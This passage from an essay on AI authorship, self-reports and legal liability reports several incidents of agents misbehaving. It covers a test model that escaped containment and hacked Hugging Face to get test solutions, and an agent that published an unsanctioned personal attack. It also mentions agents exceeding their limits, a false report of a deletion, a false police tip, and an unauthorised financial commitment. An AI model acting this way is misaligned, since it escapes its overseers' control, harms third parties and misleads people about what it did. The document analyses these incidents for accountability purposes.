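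In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog Computational Complexity had mentioned the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, but Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company. The blog's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) accepts his position for that paper. The closest comparison it gives is the paper verifying the Higgs boson, which lists only "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author but names nearly three thousand people at the end. It says OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal, and should name at least one person to handle correspondence. It also argues that a model becomes a tool once a company releases it to the public, so an outsider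 who proves something with it need not list the company as an author.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argued against putting people's names on a proof that a model had produced by itself, because this would give readers a false picture of what the model had done and of people's own intellectual work. OpenAI staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

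This separates credit from responsibility, which authorship normally joins. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, insists on human authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes one of the declaration's writers, who called it "very clever and extremely political" to take all the responsibility and no credit. The blog adds that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

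OpenAI is right that a human byline on a machine's proof would be false. But a company can accept responsibility for a proof without giving readers anybody to ask about it. Scientific American reported that experts who worked through the nearly 250 pages of the ten results grew frustrated with the work's academic rigour. Revue21's *Maths et IA* reports that in October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers in one night, none signed by an author. At that volume, taking responsibility for correctness means little unless specific people deal with the errors readers find.

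Silicon Reckoner also ran OpenAI's paragraph on authorship through Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing. Pangram classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-written. The blogger gives no opinion on Pangram's reliability, which matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI published the sentence on its own site as its own position. That makes it the company's statement, whoever wrote it. Grok's apology, however well written, lacked this kind of company approval.

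Anthropic has named its model as an author. In August 2026 it released what it calls "Claude's paper", on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Claude raised the share proved to lie there from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the proof and then wrote a short note for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. Anthropic kept the note separate from the paper, so readers can tell the model's text from the text that people at the company wrote and can explain.

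The company does not always do it this way. In November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as his own work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports two reactions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that there was at least a human author to consult, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Both reactions are reasonable, since readers can write to a named person, but that person may not yet be able to explain the proof.

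A model's name on a paper is honest only if readers know the name belongs to a model. Most mathematicians will recognise "Claude" as one. *AICID* describes Project Rachel, in which an AI identity published more than a dozen papers, collected citations, and was invited by a journal editor to review someone else's work.

### What a model's account of itself is worth

People believe a human confession partly because the person confessing has something to lose. A chatbot loses nothing by apologising, as readers quoted by IBTimes UK noticed, and any harm falls on the company, which did not write the apology.

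How far a statement should change a reader's mind depends on this ratio:

P(statement, if the claim is true) / P(statement, if the claim is false)

Suppose a chatbot told to apologise for a fault does so 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the fault exists. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the apology should leave the reader exactly as unsure as before. Now suppose somebody asks an agent, in neutral words, whether it deleted a file, and it answers yes 90 per cent of the time when it did and 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. The ratio is 3, so a yes should make a reader who began at even odds 75 per cent sure that the agent deleted the file. An AI system's account of its own actions can therefore be evidence, but its strength depends on the question, which screenshots usually omit.

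Grok's two replies are an example from one chatbot and don't measure how often models reverse themselves. Leading prompts also don't explain every inaccurate account. The agent Ash wrongly reported that it had deleted a secret, though nobody had asked it to say so. Finke and Casper found that some models also favour their maker when the company is the subject.

The easiest way to check a model's account is to ask again in different words, including words that invite the opposite answer. A consistent account is more credible, though it can still be wrong. Mythos 5, for example, kept finding reasons to think that a real software maintainer was simulated.

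Logs are much better evidence than a model's own account, because they record what the system did at the time. OpenAI released a model's "narration of its thinking process" with each of its ten results, which is one more such account. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result on the zeta function, along with detailed transcripts of the work. Readers can use the transcripts to check whether the agents really downloaded 54 papers to see if anyone had found the result before, and how much a person contributed. An employee who is not a mathematician set the task and then mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Transcripts can't confirm some claims, such as Anthropic's statement that "even Claude was surprised by its own finding". A log could show that the model wrote sceptical sentences, but that would not establish that it was surprised.

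The company still chooses which logs to release, so it helps when outsiders can check for themselves. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the Lean proof released alongside it. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result stands, but the paper does not describe what the computer checked. If that can happen in mathematics, where every step can be inspected, an agent's summary of a day's emails deserves at least as much suspicion.

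None of these checks gives a model's words the company's authority. Someone entitled to speak for the company has to adopt the words, and the adopted statement can still be wrong.

### "Went rogue"

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly announced that an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Many reports made the model the subject of the story, much as they had with "Grok says". According to one headline, OpenAI said its technology "acted on its own".

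Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collects the objections. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, argued that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts blame away from the company, which then does not have to say that it botched an experiment. He added that companies gain from making their products sound almost alive. The security expert Marcus Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing the guardrails, running models in badly isolated environments, and not watching them closely enough to shut them down.

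The facts support much of this. OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and a flaw in the test environment let it reach the internet. People wrote that prompt and built that environment. The suggestion that OpenAI chose the framing for publicity has less support, because the critics infer the motive from who benefited. Hutchins himself said that lawyers rather than marketers would normally write such an admission.

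The case for the word is that it describes conduct nobody ordered. OpenAI told its model to hack, but there is no evidence that anyone told it to hack Hugging Face, which it attacked because the site stored test solutions. By Yao's distinction, OpenAI authorised the goal but not the means. Saying "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would suggest that a person decided to do it, which no one has shown. It would also put the incident in the same class as the Iranian campaign, which people directed throughout.

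People who call an AI system's act "rogue" are mostly addressing whether anyone ordered it, while their critics are addressing whether anyone could have prevented it. Someone who could have prevented an act is still answerable for failing to do so, even if they did not order it. "Rogue" is defensible when it means that nobody ordered the act, but the critics are right that it is often also taken to mean that nobody could have prevented it.

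The word also suggests that a machine turned against its instructions. That fits the agent that posted to GitHub after OpenAI had restricted it to Slack, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because that model was pursuing the kind of task it had been given. The word also assumes that the system acted on its own, which is the fact outsiders can least often check, as in the MJ Rathbun case. Until somebody independent reads the developer's logs, that claim relies on the account of an interested party.

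OpenAI told an agent to hack in a test, left it a way onto the internet, and did not stop it from attacking a company outside the test.

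## Who is liable for what an agent publishes

California sued OpenAI over that attack on 16 November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is at an early stage and concerns hacking, but claims over an agent's posts also require a court to decide who is liable for something that nobody ordered or checked.

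Someone harmed by an agent's message can try several kinds of claim, all much older than AI. These claims differ greatly in how much the person must prove about what someone else knew.

### Defamation when nobody read the words

In the United States, a defamation claim generally has four parts:

1. Publication: the defendant communicated the statement to at least one person other than the plaintiff.
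2. Falsity: the statement asserts something factual about the plaintiff that is untrue and damaging. Pure opinion does not count.
3. Fault: the defendant was at least negligent about the truth. A plaintiff who is a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
4. Harm: the plaintiff lost money or standing, although courts sometimes presume this.

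Publication is easier to prove against an agent than against a chatbot. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an answer from ChatGPT, the company called it "a private drafting tool" whose users own the output, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. On this view, showing a draft to one user is not publication. Someone whose agent posts straight to a blog can't rely on this argument.

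Whether a court could find a statement false depends on its wording. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh presented invented details as fact, and a court could find those false. The phrase "his little fiefdom" is opinion. The claim that he felt threatened is a guess about his motives, which a court could treat as fact or as opinion.

Fault is the hardest issue, because an operator who has not read a sentence cannot know that it is false. Dickinson (2026), however, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that defamation has never required the defendant to write the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", though nobody had intended the insult. By the same reasoning, a company can be at fault for how it designed or ran the machine that produced a libel.

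Dickinson also relies on a rule set out by the law professor Eugene Volokh that anyone who learns they have published a damaging falsehood must remove or correct it. Volokh compares failing to do so to leaving graffiti on one's wall after finding out about it. This rule probably provides the best claim against MJ Rathbun's operator. Even if the operator had not read the attack before it was published, the agent reported the angry reactions, Shambaugh publicly disputed the contents, and the post stayed up.

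### Walters v. OpenAI

ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*). Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

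Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, arguing instead that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut an expert's evidence that OpenAI worked hard to reduce such errors. He also conceded that he had suffered no harm.

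Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from such a weak case, but sees two problems in the court's reasoning. If warnings about mistakes are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody can win one. OpenAI also largely sets the industry's standards, so it will nearly always pass if courts use those standards to judge whether it took enough care.

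The ruling does not bind other courts. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, mentions no appeal and doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more. Tedone adds that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, because claimants there must show serious harm and the only reader did not believe the statement.

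Neither the first ground nor the third would protect most agents' operators. A stranger who finds an attack through a search engine has not clicked past a series of warnings, and a public post can reach far more people than one sceptical journalist. The ruling on negligence is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, who would still need evidence of what a careful operator does. Reading an accusation against a named person before it is published seems an obvious example of such care.

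### Two German courts

German courts have been much more willing to treat an AI system's words as the company's own. In August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organisations described as heavily dependent on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court issued an interim order prohibiting xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true.

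The court held that xAI is responsible for the posts because it operates the account, and that it had in any case adopted them by presenting them there. The court also rejected the idea that users discount what an AI writes, reasoning that they would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court could apply ordinary press law because Grok had published the statement. The published order lists its finality as unknown.

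Google lost a similar case in Munich on 28 May 2026. Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a term Google's search box suggested. The AI Overview, a summary Google places above its results, began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with other firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

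LG München I (2026), the regional court, found that these were Google's own statements and not search results. Google argued that users know they should check AI text against the links. The court replied that a chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It added that there would be a gap in liability if Google were not responsible, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites, none of which had made the accusation.

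In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the theory of liability in the German ruling against Google unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary. The ruling may be overturned, since Google announced an appeal in June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

A plaintiff seeking this kind of injunction in Germany does not have to prove fault, so neither court needed to ask who had read the text beforehand. The orders require the companies to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but award no damages. A court deciding on compensation would have to consider fault.

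The Hamburg case is the closest of these rulings to an agent's unsanctioned post, because Grok answered a stranger in public from its own account. But xAI had both trained the model and run the account, so the court did not have to decide whether the developer or the operator was liable.

### American cases still in progress

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI defamed him by saying he had a criminal record, had shot a man and had faced accusations of sexual assault. Google does not argue that any of this is true. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that the alleged facts be conceivable.

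Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the system he is suing over. He alleges that Google's AI generated a statement admitting it had shown false claims about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he cannot argue that the AI's output is habitually false and then rely on it as evidence. The judge replied that she could not assume, before hearing evidence, that the output was always false. She was right on procedure, but the figure should count for very little at trial unless Google's records support it, because the chatbot could have made it up, as it allegedly made up a criminal record.

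Proving actual malice raises the same problem. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory on this point "sensational" and asks what happens when a chatbot's output is allegedly evidence against its maker. A model's statement about what Google knew is weak evidence, for the same reasons that Grok's "apology" was. Complaints that Starbuck sent to Google would be much stronger evidence, because they would show what people at the company had been told.

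Starbuck also sued Meta in 2025, over a statement that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, but they settled before any ruling on the merits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement in an AI Overview. Lambert reports in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Google had the case moved to federal court and that Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back to state court. None of these cases has yet led to an American judgment requiring a company to pay for a false statement by its AI.

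### Negligence and the airline's chatbot

A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and a loss caused by that failure. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, is an example involving a business. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applying after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

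Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

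Air Canada was liable because it had been careless in how it ran the chatbot, even though nobody at the airline had read the answer. The same reasoning would cover a customer of the bicycle shop who relied on the promise in Friday's video that a person checks every answer. The owner had forbidden recordings, but customers could not see that instruction.

Shambaugh's position is different because he was not the operator's customer and did not rely on anything the agent told him. Courts usually deal with a stranger's damaged reputation through defamation law, which includes protections for speech. They are unlikely to let a plaintiff avoid those protections by calling the claim negligence.

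### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the company that made a product rather than the person who used it. In the United States, a plaintiff who claims that a design was faulty usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a New York University clinic urged the court in the *Walters* case to ask whether OpenAI could have adopted such an alternative.

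For an agent, the obvious alternative design is one that blocks publishing until a person approves. OpenClaw has published both a strict and a looser default rule on asking before public posts, so a plaintiff could point to the strict one. The defendant would argue that constant requests for approval make an agent useless, and that a rule in a text file might not have stopped the post anyway. A lock in the posting tool would be a better example of a safer design.

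Product liability faces two further obstacles that are harder to overcome. It developed to deal with injuries to people and damage to property, and even Dickinson, who thinks strict liability (liability without proof of fault) is a workable option for AI, suggests it for physical injuries. Product liability also applies mainly to commercial sellers, and OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone can download and change.

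### The rule that a principal answers for an agent

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule looks like a good fit for software that acts on someone's behalf, although the law's "agent" is a person and the rule has two important limits. First, someone who hires an independent contractor to produce a result, and leaves the method to the contractor, is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Second, an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of his own (a "frolic"), but is still liable when the employee makes only a minor deviation (a "detour").

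Yao bases a scheme for AI agents on these distinctions. Courts would use the agent's log to classify each harmful step by how it related to the person's request.

| What the log shows | Closest existing rule | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled every step | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | Independent contractor | The developer or whoever deployed the agent, unless the person approved the means |
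| The agent gave advice and a person acted on it | Professional malpractice | Shared, depending on whether the person could check the advice |
| The agent replaced the goal with another | Frolic | The developer |

The second row is based on Sebastian Heyneman's case. His agent contacted people connected with the Davos meeting, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and then agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would not hold him to the sponsorship merely because he had asked for access to Davos. The company that let an agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation might be liable instead. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to make payments, he would share the blame.

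This is a sensible way to divide the loss between Heyneman and a software company, but it leaves out the businessman, who negotiated with something that appeared to have Heyneman's permission to make a deal. Under ordinary contract law, he could argue that Heyneman had created that appearance. The contractor rule concerns liability for wrongs such as negligence, not whether two parties have a contract.

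A deeper weakness of the contractor comparison is that nobody can sue a program. The law can free a hirer from liability because the victim can still sue the contractor. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place, which works when that party is a company with money and control over the agent's permissions.

### Two answers for MJ Rathbun

Yao also applies the scheme to MJ Rathbun, dividing the case into stages. The operator first set the agent a lawful goal of contributing code, answering comments and blogging. The agent then turned a rejection into a personal attack, which moves the case towards a frolic. It published the attack without confirmation, which again raises the question of design.

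The log could support either of two classifications of the attack. The agent planned to "build a case for AI contributor rights", an aim its operator had never given it. If that was a new goal, the attack was a frolic, and the developer, not the operator, is liable for the agent's act. But the operator had told the agent to reply without asking and to blog often, and the personality file included "Don't stand down". The attack could therefore also be an unauthorised means of doing an authorised job, in which case the operator's permissions count heavily in deciding the operator's liability.

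The second reading fits the evidence better. An agent ordered to respond to comments, publish and not back down did not have to change its goal much to publish an angry response. Yao counts it against operators if they knowingly gave an agent autonomy, and also asks whether they ignored warning signs. This approach is easier to defend than releasing an operator from all liability whenever an agent describes its plans in new terms.

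For developers, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk act and gets confirmation before carrying it out.
- It shows how certain it is and where its information came from.
- It checks at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- Whoever controls the logging keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

If logs are missing or selective, a court could draw an inference against the party that controlled them. This would give a company running agents on its own servers a strong incentive to keep complete logs. MJ Rathbun ran on its operator's virtual machine, so in that case the inference would be against the operator. Yao concedes that the standard is untested and that users may get used to approving everything.

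### Whether existing law is enough

Yao and Dickinson agree that courts already have most of the concepts they need, but Yao also wants a defined standard of care for agents. Dickinson wants judges to apply general rules case by case. He warns that special laws for new machines become outdated and tend to favour the large companies that help to write them. His examples include early American laws on lifts, such as a Minnesota rule that required lift operators to have a licence only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

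Dickinson accepts that plaintiffs may be unable to find the human mistake behind an AI system's act. He suggests several responses. One is to let the plaintiff bear the loss, since the law does not compensate every misfortune. Another is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court presumes carelessness if that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. A third, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, is to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

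The presumption of carelessness would do little against developers, because even careful ones produce models that sometimes invent things. It is more promising against an operator who gave an agent a public blog and never looked at it. Diamantis's average would be hard to calculate for defamation, because nobody counts how many false accusations human bloggers make per thousand posts.

The German rulings are good evidence for Dickinson, because both courts reached their results mainly through two old provisions of the civil code. The evidence against him is that general rules have not produced predictable answers. Courts in Georgia and Munich heard much the same argument, that users know better than to trust AI, and weighed it in opposite ways. This partly reflects different readers and different national law, but an operator deciding today whether a warning label is enough protection would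 learn little from the two rulings.

Dickinson's AI examples also mostly involve a company that designed the system and can be sued, such as OpenAI, Meta or Tesla. His analysis is less useful where one party trained the model, another wrote the agent program, and a third set it running under a false name.

### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law would defeat Air Canada's argument, as the tribunal understood it, without any need to consider the chatbot's legal status.

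The law alone does not make anyone liable, so the plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim. The defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The owner of the bicycle shop could not argue in defence that the agent made Friday's video by itself, but could argue that a clear ban on recordings made the video unforeseeable, or that the software's maker was to blame for letting the agent ignore the ban.

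Those two pleas rest on nearly the same facts, because an agent's independence is often the reason its operator did not foresee what it would do. Courts will have to decide how specifically an operator must have been able to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have foreseen a post about Shambaugh's "fiefdom", but anyone who tells an agent to be combative, publish often and not ask can foresee that it may insult somebody unfairly. AB 316 will matter a good deal if courts require only that general foresight, but if they require foresight of the particular post, defendants will again be able to rely on the agent's independence, by arguing that it made the post unforeseeable.

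### Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 US federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Under it, courts may not treat the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating the information.

Volokh argues that this does not protect an AI company from claims over its own model's output, because the company helped to create that output. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), he expects American law to treat Google's AI and its ordinary search results differently, much as the Munich court did. The statute's wording supports him, but this is a scholar's reading, not a ruling, and the *Walters* decision rested on other grounds.

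When an agent posts on a site such as GitHub or Moltbook, the site can probably claim immunity because someone else provided the content. That provider is the people and companies behind the agent, even if nobody can say which of them contributed what. X has a weaker claim to immunity for Grok's posts, because the same corporate group runs the site and the model.

The law also protects users, so an operator could argue that the words came from another provider, the company whose model wrote them. A court should be sceptical, because someone who wrote the agent's instructions and gave it a blog is responsible at least "in part" for the result. The argument is stronger if the operator gave a neutral instruction and the agent wrote something libellous.

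### The false tip and the problem of intent

Criminal liability often requires more than carelessness. Under one part of Pennsylvania's law on false reports, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime "when he knows he has no information". The false murder tip fits that description very well, except that it was sent by Anthropic's model rather than a person.

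Anthropic is a legal person, as companies generally are, but a company knows things through its employees. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model had sent it. If so, nobody there knew about the tip when the model sent it. The employees who designed the test knew that the model would carry out tasks on randomly selected websites. They may have been careless, but being careless is not enough to "know" that a report is false.

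Even if the model's chain of thought included a sentence stating that the model had no information, the knowledge element would still be missing, because the law requires that a person have that knowledge. A human tester who typed the same words into the same form would have had both the knowledge and the legal status to be charged. In this case, nobody the state could charge had both committed the act and had the knowledge. According to the newspaper, police called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded better safeguards.

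Someone who orders an agent to send a false tip is in a different position, because that person knows the tip is false and uses the agent much as others would use a letter. The gap particularly affects unsanctioned messages. Legislators could narrow it by also punishing people who recklessly cause a false report. Such a law should satisfy Dickinson because it would not need to mention AI.

### Operator, developer or host

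Shambaugh could in principle try to hold any of four parties liable. One of them, the maker of the agent program, is easy to overlook because it is neither the operator nor the company that trained the model.

| Party | What it could have done | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Read posts first, or removed the attack | Anonymous, and perhaps unable to pay |
| Maker of the agent program | Required approval before any post about a named person | Gives away software that operators can change |
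| Developer of the model | Trained the model not to write such attacks | Outsiders do not know which of several models wrote it |
| Host of the blog | Removed the attack after a complaint | Section 230 |

The strongest case is for holding the operator liable first. Only the operator chose the instructions, granted the permissions and could have stopped the agent on any of the six days it kept running. Liability would also give operators a reason to read what their agents publish. The counterargument is that hobbyists do not understand what they are switching on, and that most could not pay a large judgment.

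Developers can pay damages, and one change to a model can prevent the same harm by thousands of agents. But a model that can write a fair criticism of a named person can also write an unfair one, and the developer does not see where its customers' agents post. Holding the developer liable for every libel would impose the strict liability that the court in *Walters* refused. A claim would be stronger if the developer had left out a known and cheap safeguard. Safeguards on publishing usually belong in the agent program, so a company that sells both the model and the program bears more responsibility than one that supplies only the model.

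Hosts can act fastest, and a duty to remove posts after a complaint would help people like Shambaugh. But it would also help anyone who wants accurate criticism taken down, because deleting a post takes less work than investigating it. This risk was one reason for protecting hosts from liability, and it applies whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

A host may still be able to identify the operator. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or email provider to disclose who holds an account. Many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit, to protect anonymous critics. MJ Rathbun's operator used separate accounts and several model providers, so a plaintiff might need more than one order, possibly in more than one country. Each order would reveal only the details the operator gave when signing up. If those were also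 false, Shambaugh would be unable to find the operator despite having a good claim.

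## Laws on labelling AI messages and reporting incidents

Labelling laws require someone to tell the audience that a message comes from an AI system. They apply earlier than a lawsuit, which a victim can bring only after the harm, and only if they can find somebody to sue. Reporting laws require a company to tell the authorities when its system has done something seriously wrong.

### What Article 50 requires

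Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides the labelling duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it, or puts it into use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal activities. The bicycle shop is a deployer. If it had bought its agent from a software company, that company would be the provider.

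| Duty | Who | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Chatbots, voice assistants, agents | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | Provider | Text, images, audio, video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes so that people notice | Deployer | Images, audio, video | 2 August 2026 |
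| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Published text | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) says the extra time covers only the machine-readable marks, so deployers got no delay. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* adds a third date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detectors work across companies. Authorities can fine an offender up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

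The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties but do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and identify "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with them. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks.

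A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but the Commission accepts this only where there is "almost no doubt left". It lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do not meet this standard. A customer who messages a shop at three in the morning may have little reason to expect a person, but the shop's AI agent still has to identify itself.

The *RealityTest* results suggest that many models would not meet this standard by themselves, and that an operator can suppress most disclosure with one sentence. The Commission holds the provider responsible regardless of who deploys the system, so a product with that weakness looks hard to defend. However, Article 50 applies to finished systems, and a provider can display a permanent notice on the screen regardless of what the model writes.

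### A label on a message nobody planned

The shop's three messages fall under different duties. Monday's boast needs a machine-readable mark but no visible label, because ordinary advertising text does not count as informing the public unless it makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. Wednesday's recording needs both the mark and a label, because the European Commission counts a simulated person as a deepfake if that person "can plausibly exist", which covers Dana. Friday's video closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff.

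The duty does not depend on an intent to deceive. The Commission treats whether something is a deepfake as an objective question, so the owner would still have the duty even if the agent made the video unasked. A person or organisation counts as a deployer if they decided to use the system and for what purposes, even if they have no technical control over it.

The duty is still hard to meet for posts that nobody approved. Text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An unapproved post on such a matter will hardly ever meet these conditions, so it almost always needs a label. But the deployer, who is responsible for the label, may not know that the post exists. A deployer in this position can comply only beforehand, by making the posting tool label everything the agent publishes.

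The provider's duties fit unprompted messages better because they concern how the system works, regardless of who starts it. But it is unclear who the provider of an agent like MJ Rathbun would be. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but the guidelines exempt makers of components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw contains no model, so its maker could claim that exemption. The operator who connected it to a model might then be the provider. The exemption for personal use would not cover the operator as a provider, because it applies only to deployers. The guidelines do not discuss such a case.

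Even a clear answer would have come too late for Shambaugh, since the attack appeared in February. The guidelines now call for an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an AI but did not name the person it was acting for, which Shambaugh needed to know. This duty may not cover a blog post, because the Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange. It more clearly covers the agent's comment under the closed pull request.

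The Act's research exemption may not cover the laboratory cases, because it applies to testing before a system reaches the market but not to testing "in real world conditions". A developer could argue that an agent meant to stay in a closed environment was never in a real-world test, even if it reached the internet. It would be strange, though, to exempt a company because its containment failed. The German wiki posts do not settle the question because they ended before Article 50 applied.

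Websites that just carry the messages are not deployers, so neither GitHub nor the wiki has to label them. The Commission only encourages such websites to keep any marks that others have added.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity, but only with intent to deceive and in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who did not know about a post can hardly have intended to deceive anyone with it. The law would not have applied to MJ Rathbun anyway, because the agent was not trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

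Telephone calls come under a stricter rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires consent before a call with an artificial voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 without proving that the caller intended harm. If the shop's agent called customers in Dana's voice without being asked to, the dispute would be over whether the owner or the software company made the calls. The owner's ignorance would matter mainly to whether a court raised the damages for wilfulness. The weight of the commission's ruling is uncertain because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts need not follow the commission's reading of the Act.

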